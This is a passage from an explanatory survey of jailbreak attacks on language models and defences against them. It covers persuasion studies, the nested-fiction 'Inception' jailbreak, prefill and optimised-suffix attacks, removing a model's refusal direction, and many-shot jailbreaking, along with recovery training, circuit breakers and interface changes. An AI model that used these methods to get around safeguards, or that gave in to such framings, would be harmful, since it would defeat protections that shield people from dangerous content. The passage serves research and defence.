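4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores the answers against the policy. It does not see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to write misleading reasoning.

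The bookseller's policy might allow any amount of detective fiction but forbid a character from revealing the ending of a novel in the catalogue. A model that recalls this rule while reasoning can recognise that it still applies despite the dying detective. The method can also help with requests in unfamiliar forms. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model decoded a request written in a cipher, recognised that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

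OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer legitimate requests. This is better than heavier penalties alone would achieve, because a written policy can specify where fiction is acceptable. But the past-tense attack still usually worked on o1-preview, an early model in the series. The model has to remember the policy and apply the right part of it, and a prompt can influence how it applies the policy.

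A user can also interfere with a model's reasoning more directly. *Chain-of-Thought Spoofing Targets Reasoning AI Models* (Papp, 2026) reports an attack that exploits models' tendency to judge the source of a text by its style. This tendency means they can mistake an outsider's words for their own reasoning. The weakness comes from how models tell speakers apart, so better policy training might not remove it.

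### From refusals to safe completions

Both training methods described so far mostly teach a model to either answer a request or refuse it. OpenAI moved away from this choice with GPT-5 in August 2025, using an approach its researchers called safe completions. This approach trains the model based on the safety of its answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model may explain a subject in general terms, leave out the dangerous details, or suggest a safer way to reach the user's goal.

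The reward has a simple form. One score *h* measures helpfulness and another, *s*, measures whether the answer complies with the safety policy. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the training multiplies them:

$$r(x,y)=h(x,y)\,s(x,y).$$

In the earlier example of the dying detective, suppose the invented scores are divided by ten and each answer's helpfulness is multiplied by its safety. Naming the murderer then scores 1.0 × 0 = 0, and declining to write the scene scores 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. The model could instead write the scene but have the detective die before he can say the name. If that answer is 0.7 helpful and fully safe, it scores 0.7, higher than the other two.

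Multiplying the scores stops a prompt from making a forbidden answer win by raising its helpfulness score, because the total stays at zero. Multiplication may not be the most important part, though, since the third answer would also have won under the original weighted sum, with 8.2 against 6.0 for the spoiler. Much of the improvement comes from giving the model a useful alternative to refusing, so that safety and helpfulness conflict less often.

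OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave safer responses than its predecessor o3 to questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. The approach also makes lying about intent less useful, because if the answer contains nothing dangerous, it matters much less whether the person asking is really a chemistry teacher.

Another model still assigns the safety score *s*. An attacker gains nothing by raising *h* when *s* is zero, but a story that makes a harmful answer look safe can still help. Safe completions also leave some requests unresolved, because a professional may need the details that the model withholds. The developer still has to check who those users are.

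### Persuasion against models that reason

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of ordinary social pressure. It began with GPT-4o mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. Over 28,000 conversations, classic persuasion techniques raised the model's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked each model for help with synthesising six regulated substances, and tested seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Each prompt had a control version of similar length and tone without the persuasive element. In the authority test, for example, a famous scientist asks the question in one version and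 a stranger asks it in the other. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, 126,000 in total.

Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19.

| Principle | What the prompt adds | Control | Persuasion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
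| Authority | A respected expert asks | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has just answered a milder request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A family member asks | 23% | 45% | 22 |

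Without commitment, the average rise is about 12 points instead of 16. Commitment is also the only one of the seven principles whose example needs an earlier exchange with the model, which makes it similar to gradual escalation over a long conversation. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the effect of each principle depended heavily on how they worded it.

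Compliance with the control prompts, which lacked the persuasive element, ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than any single principle produced. Several of these prompts already cast the model as a chemistry student, and the control for social proof described the synthesis as a common topic in university courses. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding one more social cue to requests that often already included a role or an excuse, not the effect of the role itself.

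The percentages also don't show how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes discussed, which makes a change easier to detect but puts the baseline near the middle. The percentage might change much less for a request that a model almost always refuses. The tests also used the companies' smaller models, and newer ones have since appeared.

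Scoring raises another difficulty. A language model sorted the answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with human ratings. Partial compliance meant naming the chemicals but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures. A model trained on safe completions might give such answers by design, so any compliance rate that counts them includes some that the developer would consider successes. For some substances, though, the policy might forbid even naming the chemicals.

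Compliance rose 16 points for the reasoning models and almost 39 for GPT-4o mini, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. That may be right, but they also changed the request, and they describe the earlier one, which asked the model to insult the user, as easier. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require running the same model on the same prompts with reasoning switched on and off.

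The models did sometimes identify the tactic in their reasoning. In the test of praise, one wrote that "The user is trying to butter me up". Praise was among the weakest principles, which fits the idea that noticing a tactic weakens it, though the researchers expect attackers to respond with subtler appeals. They attribute the effect of persuasion both to human writing, from which models learn that people defer to experts and return favours, and to human feedback, which then rewards models for being agreeable. Only the feedback involves competing objectives. The patterns learned from human writing would remain even if a developer balanced the rewards perfectly, because the model has them before feedback training begins.

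A developer could use consistency training to teach the model to give the same answer to the control and persuasive prompts, which already form pairs. This would help only where the model refuses the control prompt. In nearly half of the commitment conversations and more than half of the social proof ones, the control prompt already got some degree of help, so the developer would first have to get the model to refuse those control prompts.

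### Did the fix for "Inception" last?

The Inception jailbreak is a rare public case of an old prompt returning after a company had marked it as fixed. It uses nested fiction, asking the model to imagine one scenario and then a second inside it, where the model behaves as though it had no safety rules. Kuszmar reported the jailbreak, and the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

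The jailbreak worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with nearly identical wording. Another researcher reported a second jailbreak, which starts by asking the model how it should not reply, and it worked on seven of the eight. The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but was more concerned that they worked across so many services.

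The only vendor reply printed in the note came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek said the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example, so nothing had leaked. It therefore called the attack a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

DeepSeek's distinction is reasonable, since nobody had broken into its servers or read its hidden instructions, but a traditional jailbreak can still be systemic. The eight services are unlikely to share faulty code, but they all rely on models trained both to continue stories and to refuse harmful requests. That would explain why the same fiction worked on so many of them, and it suggests fixing the problem with training and filters.

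According to the note's general remarks, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X contain no statements from those companies. The note therefore doesn't show which companies changed a model, which added a filter, and which did nothing.

Kuszmar returned to the subject in July 2026 with *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The article described several systemic weaknesses shared by nearly all major language models, and called for slower deployment and large-scale research into their safety. According to the article *Anthropic* (2026) on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, two of seven jailbreaks worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut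 in November 2026, he tried Inception again and found Claude still vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered his emails.

If the retest is accurate, Inception was not closed even to the reported prompt, the lowest of the three grades. According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher argued that even the most basic blocklist would have blocked it. He is right about exact repeats, but a blocklist would have stopped little else, since an attacker could change a few words. The lack of one also doesn't show whether Anthropic tried to train against nested fiction more broadly.

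The strength of the evidence from a retest depends first on the number of attempts. Ordinary software exploits tend to work every time, as *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) points out, but repeating an attack on a language model gives varying answers and success rates. Suppose a fix had cut a prompt's success rate from 90% to 5%. A tester who tried the prompt ten times would still have about a 40% chance of seeing it work at least once. He could then truthfully report that the jailbreak still worked, even though the fix was a large improvement. A success on the first try would be stronger evidence that the fix had failed.

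His result also depends on which version of Claude he tested. The same tutorial distinguishes a model from the system around it, and notes that ChatGPT's operators respond to some weaknesses within days by changing the surrounding software. Claude is likewise a series of models behind changing safeguards. A fix could have worked when Anthropic marked the report resolved, then been lost when the company released a new model or adjusted a filter. Users would see the same failure whether the fix was inadequate or later lost, but an inadequate fix needs to be improved, while preventing a lost one requires testing old prompts before each release.

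Anthropic disputed a different report, which claimed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that another model had produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that its most important safeguards operate separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal does not switch them off. This does not refute Kuszmar, whose prompts and outputs were different. But to show serious harm, a tester has to establish which model answered and whether the answer was useful.

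Severity is also hard for outsiders to establish. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing it. The jailbreaks in Kuszmar's July account produced recipes for petrol bombs and instructions for making methamphetamine, but also advice on building a uranium enrichment plant. Petrol bomb recipes are easy to find elsewhere. The enrichment advice could be alarming or useless depending on its accuracy, which a layman cannot judge, and a model's confident tone is no evidence that it is accurate.

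One tester's rerun can therefore show that a particular prompt sometimes still works, which is enough to cast doubt on the word "resolved", but not how often it works or whether Anthropic's defences against fiction have improved overall. Futurism had earlier reported a similar case, in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery. Companies could prevent the most obvious of these failures by rerunning reported prompts many times against every new release, much as OpenAI did with old cyber jailbreaks before releasing Astra.

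## Attacks on the opening words of an answer

A customer who invents a dying detective gives the bookseller's assistant a reason to answer. Another customer might skip the reason and try to control how the answer begins. A language model generates each token based on the tokens before it, so if the reply already starts with "The murderer is", a name is by far the most natural continuation.

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. In a suffix attack, the attacker uses a computer search to find text that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to write such an opening itself. Both attacks work because refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

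### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this weakness shallow safety alignment. They studied small open models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families. Each came in a base version, which had only been pretrained, and a chat version, which had also had safety training. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

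The researchers then forced the base models, which had no refusal training, to start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them refuse by teaching them little more than the first words.

To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues paired each request *x* with a harmful answer *y*. At every position *k* in that answer, they compared the chat model's predictions for the next token with the base model's:

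$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

The chat model's per-token KL divergence from the base model, the same kind of divergence used in the RLHF objective, was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

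An ordinary safety test can miss this. The probability of a complete harmful answer *h* is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_{\text{opening}}\mid x)\;\pi(h_{\text{rest}}\mid x,h_{\text{opening}}).$$

Suppose refusal training reduces the share of answers that the bookseller's assistant begins with "The murderer is" from 90% to 0.1%. Both before and after training, it follows those words with the right name 95% of the time. Spoilers then fall from about 86% of answers to about 0.1%, but a customer who can supply the opening words still gets the name 95% of the time.

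### Why training stops near the surface

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training examples. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start to answer and then stop. RLHF doesn't make up for the missing examples, because it scores answers that the model generates itself, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings that could be penalized.

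*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why training on a whole refusal mostly teaches its opening. Under the standard training loss, −log *p*, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If a later word has a probability of 99% because the words before it make it almost inevitable, the push is only 0.01.

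They prove a version of this, assuming that the base model is almost certain of each later token. When they measured two Llama models, the probability rose sharply after the first positions but settled at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The effect is probably real but weaker than in the theorem, so the missing examples may matter at least as much. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a training signal from many parts of the loss.

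### Prefill attacks on open models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model (whose weights are free to download) can write the start of its answer, called a prefill. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 such models from six providers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of prefill with five versions of each. An answer counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it as strong help.

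For nearly all leading models, almost every request succeeded with at least one of the 115 prefills. The number of attempts doesn't explain this. When the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests, but other leading models did so for far fewer. The most effective kind of prefill, with five tries, succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests for five of the six leading models. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

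The sixth model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, did better, although the full set of prefills still worked on 75% of requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also resisted well when the prefill came at the start of its written reasoning, with an attack success rate of 25%. Struppek and colleagues see real progress in these two reasoning models. But attacks tailored to each model raised the rates to 83.8% for Qwen and 92.2% for gpt-oss, so neither model was secure against adaptive attacks.

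Defenses against the simplest prefills have also improved somewhat. A generic phrase of agreement worked on only 19.6% of requests on average across the leading models, compared with 73.7% for the most effective kind of prefill.

These figures measure willingness to help better than danger. The judges did not check whether the instructions were correct, and the requests called more for general information than for difficult reasoning. Many of the attacks also made the model less capable. Most generic prefills cut gpt-oss's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 points, but the tailored prefill cut it by only 4.8 points, so an attacker who takes more trouble can avoid most of this loss.

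Several reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successful attacks. That is right for an open model, because its user can read the reasoning, but a company that hides the reasoning would expose less of the material.

### Training the model to recover

If the training data lacks answers that start badly and then recover, developers can add some. Qi and colleagues built examples from a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. In the bookshop, one might read "The murderer is the I'm sorry, but I can't give away endings." No human author would write such a sentence, which is why ordinary training data doesn't contain it. They then trained the Llama chat model to minimise

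$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The first term rewards the model for refusing after *k* harmful tokens. Half the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests *x′* with the model's own earlier answers *y′* to keep its normal behaviour the same. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used just 256 harmful requests.

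| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The method only slightly reduced how often judges preferred the Llama model's answers to an older OpenAI model's in a standard comparison, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues cautioned that future adaptive attacks might still defeat the method.

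The training examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens, and the protection weakens beyond that. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, an ordinary Gemma 2 model almost never refused to continue. A version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. On a test of over-refusal, it refused 12.8% of benign prompts, slightly fewer than the original model's 14.0%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that resisted short prefills, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

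Zhang and colleagues describe an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the training. They may have slightly overestimated the failures, because they looked for refusal phrases in only the 50 tokens after the prefill and would have missed later refusals. A long prefill is also less useful to an attacker than a short one, since somebody has to write it. They got theirs from a GPT model that they had trained to answer harmful requests. An attacker who has such a model needs a second one only if the second can supply something that the first cannot.

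Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. Training the model to start safely or to keep refusing for longer does not address this directly, because the model needs to be able to recover from harmful text wherever it appears.

Training methods aimed less narrowly at prefills may also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On its measure, staged training suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method developed for attacks in the prompt also lowered the average success rate of short prefills across five models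 from 49.6% to 21.7%. The improvement was very uneven. Three models ended at 5.5% or below, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. The paper concludes that some models may still need training on prefills themselves.

For reasoning models, the bad opening can be flawed reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts half of its training examples this way. The supplied reasoning leans towards helping with harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones, and the model has to learn to correct both mistakes. Including harmless requests seems sensible, because a model that practises only on harmful openings could learn to break off whenever an answer starts in an unusual way.

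### Taking prefill out of the interface

A company that runs its own model can stop accepting prefills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 notes that the public programming interface no longer lets users supply the start of an answer, though it did for earlier models. According to a *Model Migration Guide* for developers, trying to do so causes an error on both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's changelog, reports that the restriction also applies to later Claude models.

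The interface rejects prefilled requests, so this attack fails however the model would have responded. The rejection depends on the request's structure, so an attacker can't avoid it with better wording or a longer prefill. Anthropic's automated auditors can still use prefills. When they do so on Opus 4.6, the company tells the model that scores the results not to treat the behaviour as an opportunity for real-world misuse. The weakness may therefore remain in the weights, but outside users can't exploit it this way.

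The change causes problems for honest developers. Some used prefills to control the format of an answer, and the migration guide directs most of them to a separate format setting. Agno reports that before it adapted its software, conversations ending with an assistant message caused silent failures or malformed requests. Most of these problems need fixing only once, whereas over-refusal affects users for as long as the model is in service.

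The interface still accepts complete earlier messages in the assistant's name. Chat software needs this feature to resend a conversation's history, so a provider can't remove it as easily. An attacker can invent a history in which the assistant has already been helping. Anthropic considers this attack less powerful than supplying an incomplete answer, and found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable to it than Opus 4.5.

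Providers can also check an answer while the model is writing it. Zhang and colleagues use shallow alignment to do this. At intervals, the software copies the conversation so far, adds the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, and lets the model write a few tokens. Refusal training has its strongest effect just after that marker, so the model often refuses even in the middle of a harmful answer. If it does, the software stops the original answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500-token prefills.

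A second version uses a simple classifier trained on the model's activations at the inserted marker. It stopped nearly all harmful continuations on the open models tested, at every length up to 2,500 tokens, with almost no false alarms on benign tasks. It also cut the success rate of several well-known prompt attacks, including optimised suffixes, from over 50% to below 3%. The activations evidently contained information about harm that the model's next words did not reflect.

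Neither measure protects a downloaded model, because the person running it can allow prefills and leave out the check. Training has to provide the defence for open-weight models, so the results of Struppek and colleagues are more worrying than similar results for a hosted model would be.

### Suffixes found by machine

A suffix attack needs only an ordinary text box. To find a suffix, the attacker tries many strings and keeps those that make a compliant opening more likely. The string doesn't have to produce an entire harmful answer, because a shallowly aligned model tends to continue after the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that this is why targeting only the opening works. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the probability of the opening.

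Early suffixes looked like gibberish, and an input filter could detect them by their perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

If a model gives each token in a normal question a probability of 1 in 20 and each token in a gibberish suffix a probability of 1 in 10,000, the question has a perplexity of 20 and the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. With these invented numbers, adding a 20-token suffix to a 200-token question would raise the perplexity of the whole message only to about 35, so the filter has to examine short stretches of text. But a filter strict enough to catch every odd stretch might also block a customer who pastes in a list of ISBNs.

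Perplexity filters stopped being a reliable defence when fluent suffixes appeared. A search that favours natural-looking text as well as a compliant opening produces strings that the filter can't distinguish from ordinary writing. The filter was useful against one form of the attack, but it detected only how strange the text was, not its purpose.

Training avoids that limitation, because a model that can recover from a bad opening is harder to exploit whether or not the suffix reads naturally. On the same set of requests, however, recovery training removed more than 90% of successful prefill attacks but only about half of successful GCG suffix attacks. One likely reason is that a suffix search can adjust to the model it is attacking, whereas the prefills were fixed. Lyu and colleagues also note that a search could target harmful text in the middle of an answer, so protecting the opening would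 not be enough.

### Refusal inside the model

Deng and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it continues or refuses. They studied a jailbreak that moves a prompt to continue from inside the user's message to just after it, where the assistant's answer should begin. To see which attention heads made a difference, they copied the activations of individual heads from a successful jailbreak into a run where the model had refused. They then switched off the important heads one at a time. The jailbreak succeeded more often when they switched off what they call safety heads, and less often when they switched off continuation heads.

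Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. On one set of requests, the jailbreak worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat 16.0% of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered this to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Deng and colleagues turned the contest into a defence by adjusting the scores *z* that the model gives each possible next token:

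$$z_{\text{steered}}=z_{\text{normal}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}}-z_{\text{continuation}}).$$

The last two terms come from running the model with each group of heads amplified. This takes three runs per token, so the researchers trained an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the result. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 36% to 8% on one test set and from 68% to 5% on another. General knowledge was unchanged, and the score for following instructions fell from 72.5% to 71.9%, compared with 59.2% after plain fine-tuning on refusals.

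This is a much better trade-off than plain fine-tuning, but the researchers tested only one kind of jailbreak on two small models. They have not tried the method on suffixes or role-play. They also cut off every answer after 32 tokens, which is enough to see whether an answer starts to comply. But a model whose safety training affects only the first few tokens could look safe at that length and fail later.

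Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simpler structure. One can picture a model's activations at any point as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) follows their approach on two newer models and computes the direction in each layer ℓ as a difference between two averages:

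$$d_\ell=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{refused}}\big(a_\ell\big)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{answered}}\big(a_\ell\big).$$

Here *a* is the activation in that layer. The first average is over prompts that the model refuses, and the second is over prompts that it answers. When Arditi and colleagues removed the component of the activations along such a direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. A chat user can't do this, because editing activations requires access to the weights. But the results suggest that much of a model's refusal behaviour depends on a single mechanism that an attack might suppress.

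Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that found families of directions able to control refusal, and other work that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues could detect harm in models that were writing harmful text. The separation also fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the safety heads they amplified mainly helped to recognise harm in Llama and mainly governed refusal in Qwen.

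*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that they correspond to different directions in the model's activations. Pushing the model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Pushing harder towards refusal therefore can't replace better recognition of which requests to refuse.

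### Training against the worst case

Recovery training draws its bad openings at random. Adversarial training looks for the attack that does most damage to the current model and trains on that:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ -\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,a)\Big].$$

The inner step searches a set of permitted attacks 𝒜 for the one that makes the refusal *r* least likely. The outer step changes the weights to make the refusal more likely under that attack, and the two steps repeat. Suppose the bookseller's assistant has an 80% chance of refusing under one attack, 40% under a second and 5% under a third. Training on randomly chosen attacks would use all three equally often, while adversarial training would concentrate on the third.

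The result of training depends heavily on which attacks 𝒜 contains. Training R2D2 against optimised strings gave it no protection from requests phrased in the past tense. GPT-6 Astra was trained against automated attackers, and this also helped it resist prompts from an automated attacker it had not seen in training.

Lyu and colleagues apply the same objective to harmful text inserted into an answer. Searching every possible passage and position would take too long, so their method tries several random insertions and trains on the most damaging one. They present this as a first implementation of the idea. They report better resistance to insertion attacks and competitive results against prefills and several common jailbreaks, so the clearest gain is against the kind of attack used in training.

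Searching for attacks in text is slow because a token can't change by a small amount. Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations instead. The set 𝒜 then consists of changes δ to the activations, up to some maximum size, and gradients can find a damaging change quickly. One such change might have the same effect as many different prompts, including some that nobody has written. It might also correspond to no possible prompt, in which case training makes the model less useful in order to resist an attack that can't happen. If the maximum size is too small, real prompts can still push the activations further than anything in training did.

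Circuit breakers also work on activations. Developers train the model so that its activations on harmful text move away from those of the original model, while its activations on ordinary text stay close to them. If this works, a harmful answer breaks down as the model writes it, whether it began with a prefill, a suffix or a story. The training doesn't aim to produce a refusal, and because it doesn't rely on the first few tokens, it addresses shallow alignment directly.

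The training's coverage still depends on its examples. A chemistry lesson and a recipe for a poison may produce similar activations, so disrupting those behind the recipe can also damage the lesson. An attacker might also find wording that produces the same harmful content through activations the training did not change. Replaying old suffixes would not reveal that weakness, so a fair test has to let the attacker search for attacks on the finished model and target the redirected activations as well.

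## Long conversations, many examples and repeated attempts

A customer who can't write the opening words of the assistant's answer can still control the text before them. She might paste in a transcript in which an assistant gives away the endings of two hundred other novels, then ask about the one she wants. She might also work up to the question over a long conversation, or send it a thousand times with small changes. Refusal training leaves a small probability of a spoiler in every answer. A transcript or a long conversation can raise that probability, and repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one answer contains a spoiler.

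### Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. The attack became practical during 2023, when the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions in some models. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The examples didn't need to cover the topic of the final question, as long as they were varied. Examples of discrimination alone did not get the model to help with deception, but a mixture of examples from every category except deception did.

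The attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Honest users depend on this too. A bookseller can show the assistant twenty catalogue entries and get a twenty-first in the same style. Anil and colleagues found that harmful and harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve as the number of examples *n* grew:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K.$$

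The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is when there are few examples, the exponent α sets how quickly adding examples makes it more likely, and *K* is the lower limit that the left side approaches.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised *C* but hardly changed α. Training aimed at the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, had the same effect. The trained models behaved much better after short prompts, but extra examples still weakened their refusals at about the same rate.

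If *K* is zero, an attacker needs (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*) examples to bring the left side down to *L*. If *α* is 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the number of examples needed. The table applies the formula to one spoiler, with invented numbers.

| Examples in the prompt | Before training (*C* = 8, α = 0.5) | Constant doubled (*C* = 16, α = 0.5) | Exponent cut instead (*C* = 8, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
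| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

A developer who tested with one example would find that doubling the constant made the spoiler about 3,000 times rarer, but the customer could undo that by pasting in four times as much text. Lowering the exponent doesn't change the one-example result, but it is the only change in the table that still works against a long prompt.

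Larger models also had larger exponents, so they learned the bad behaviour from fewer examples. Combining the attack with another jailbreak could lower the curve without a longer prompt, which cancels some of the benefit of training.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) suggests why training might have this effect. It treats the model as if it were working out what kind of text it is reading. In this account, the model starts with some odds that the assistant in the text complies, and each example raises those odds. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction training lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

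On this account, if every example doubles the odds, an attacker needs only about ten more examples to offset a thousandfold cut in the starting odds, whereas under the power law the same cut multiplies the number needed. Arora and colleagues found that both formulas fitted real models about equally well, and they don't claim to have shown that models reason this way.

Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. Against an attack with 205 examples, Anil and colleagues found that putting sample refusals before the user's text lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the text lowered it to 2%. They left the effect of the warnings on ordinary use for later work. Because the attack was a standard one, the result also doesn't show how well the warnings would work against an attacker who knew about them.

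### Can training change the exponent?

A later experiment, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), did flatten the curve by combining fine-tuning with input sanitising. The sanitising software strips out any markers in the user's text that imitate the start of a user's or assistant's turn. An attacker can still invent other labels for the speakers, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented labels. Each training example contained a run of bad answers, and the model was trained to follow them with a good one.

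Llama 3.1 8B was tested with 48 examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. The table shows the share of its answers that a Claude model judged appropriate.

| Version | Prompts that encourage insults | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 56% |
| Original with sanitising | 27% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned with sanitising | 99% | 98% |

The fine-tuned model also refused fewer benign requests than the original and learned a harmless pattern from examples just as well. The main drawback was in long, friendly conversations, where judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

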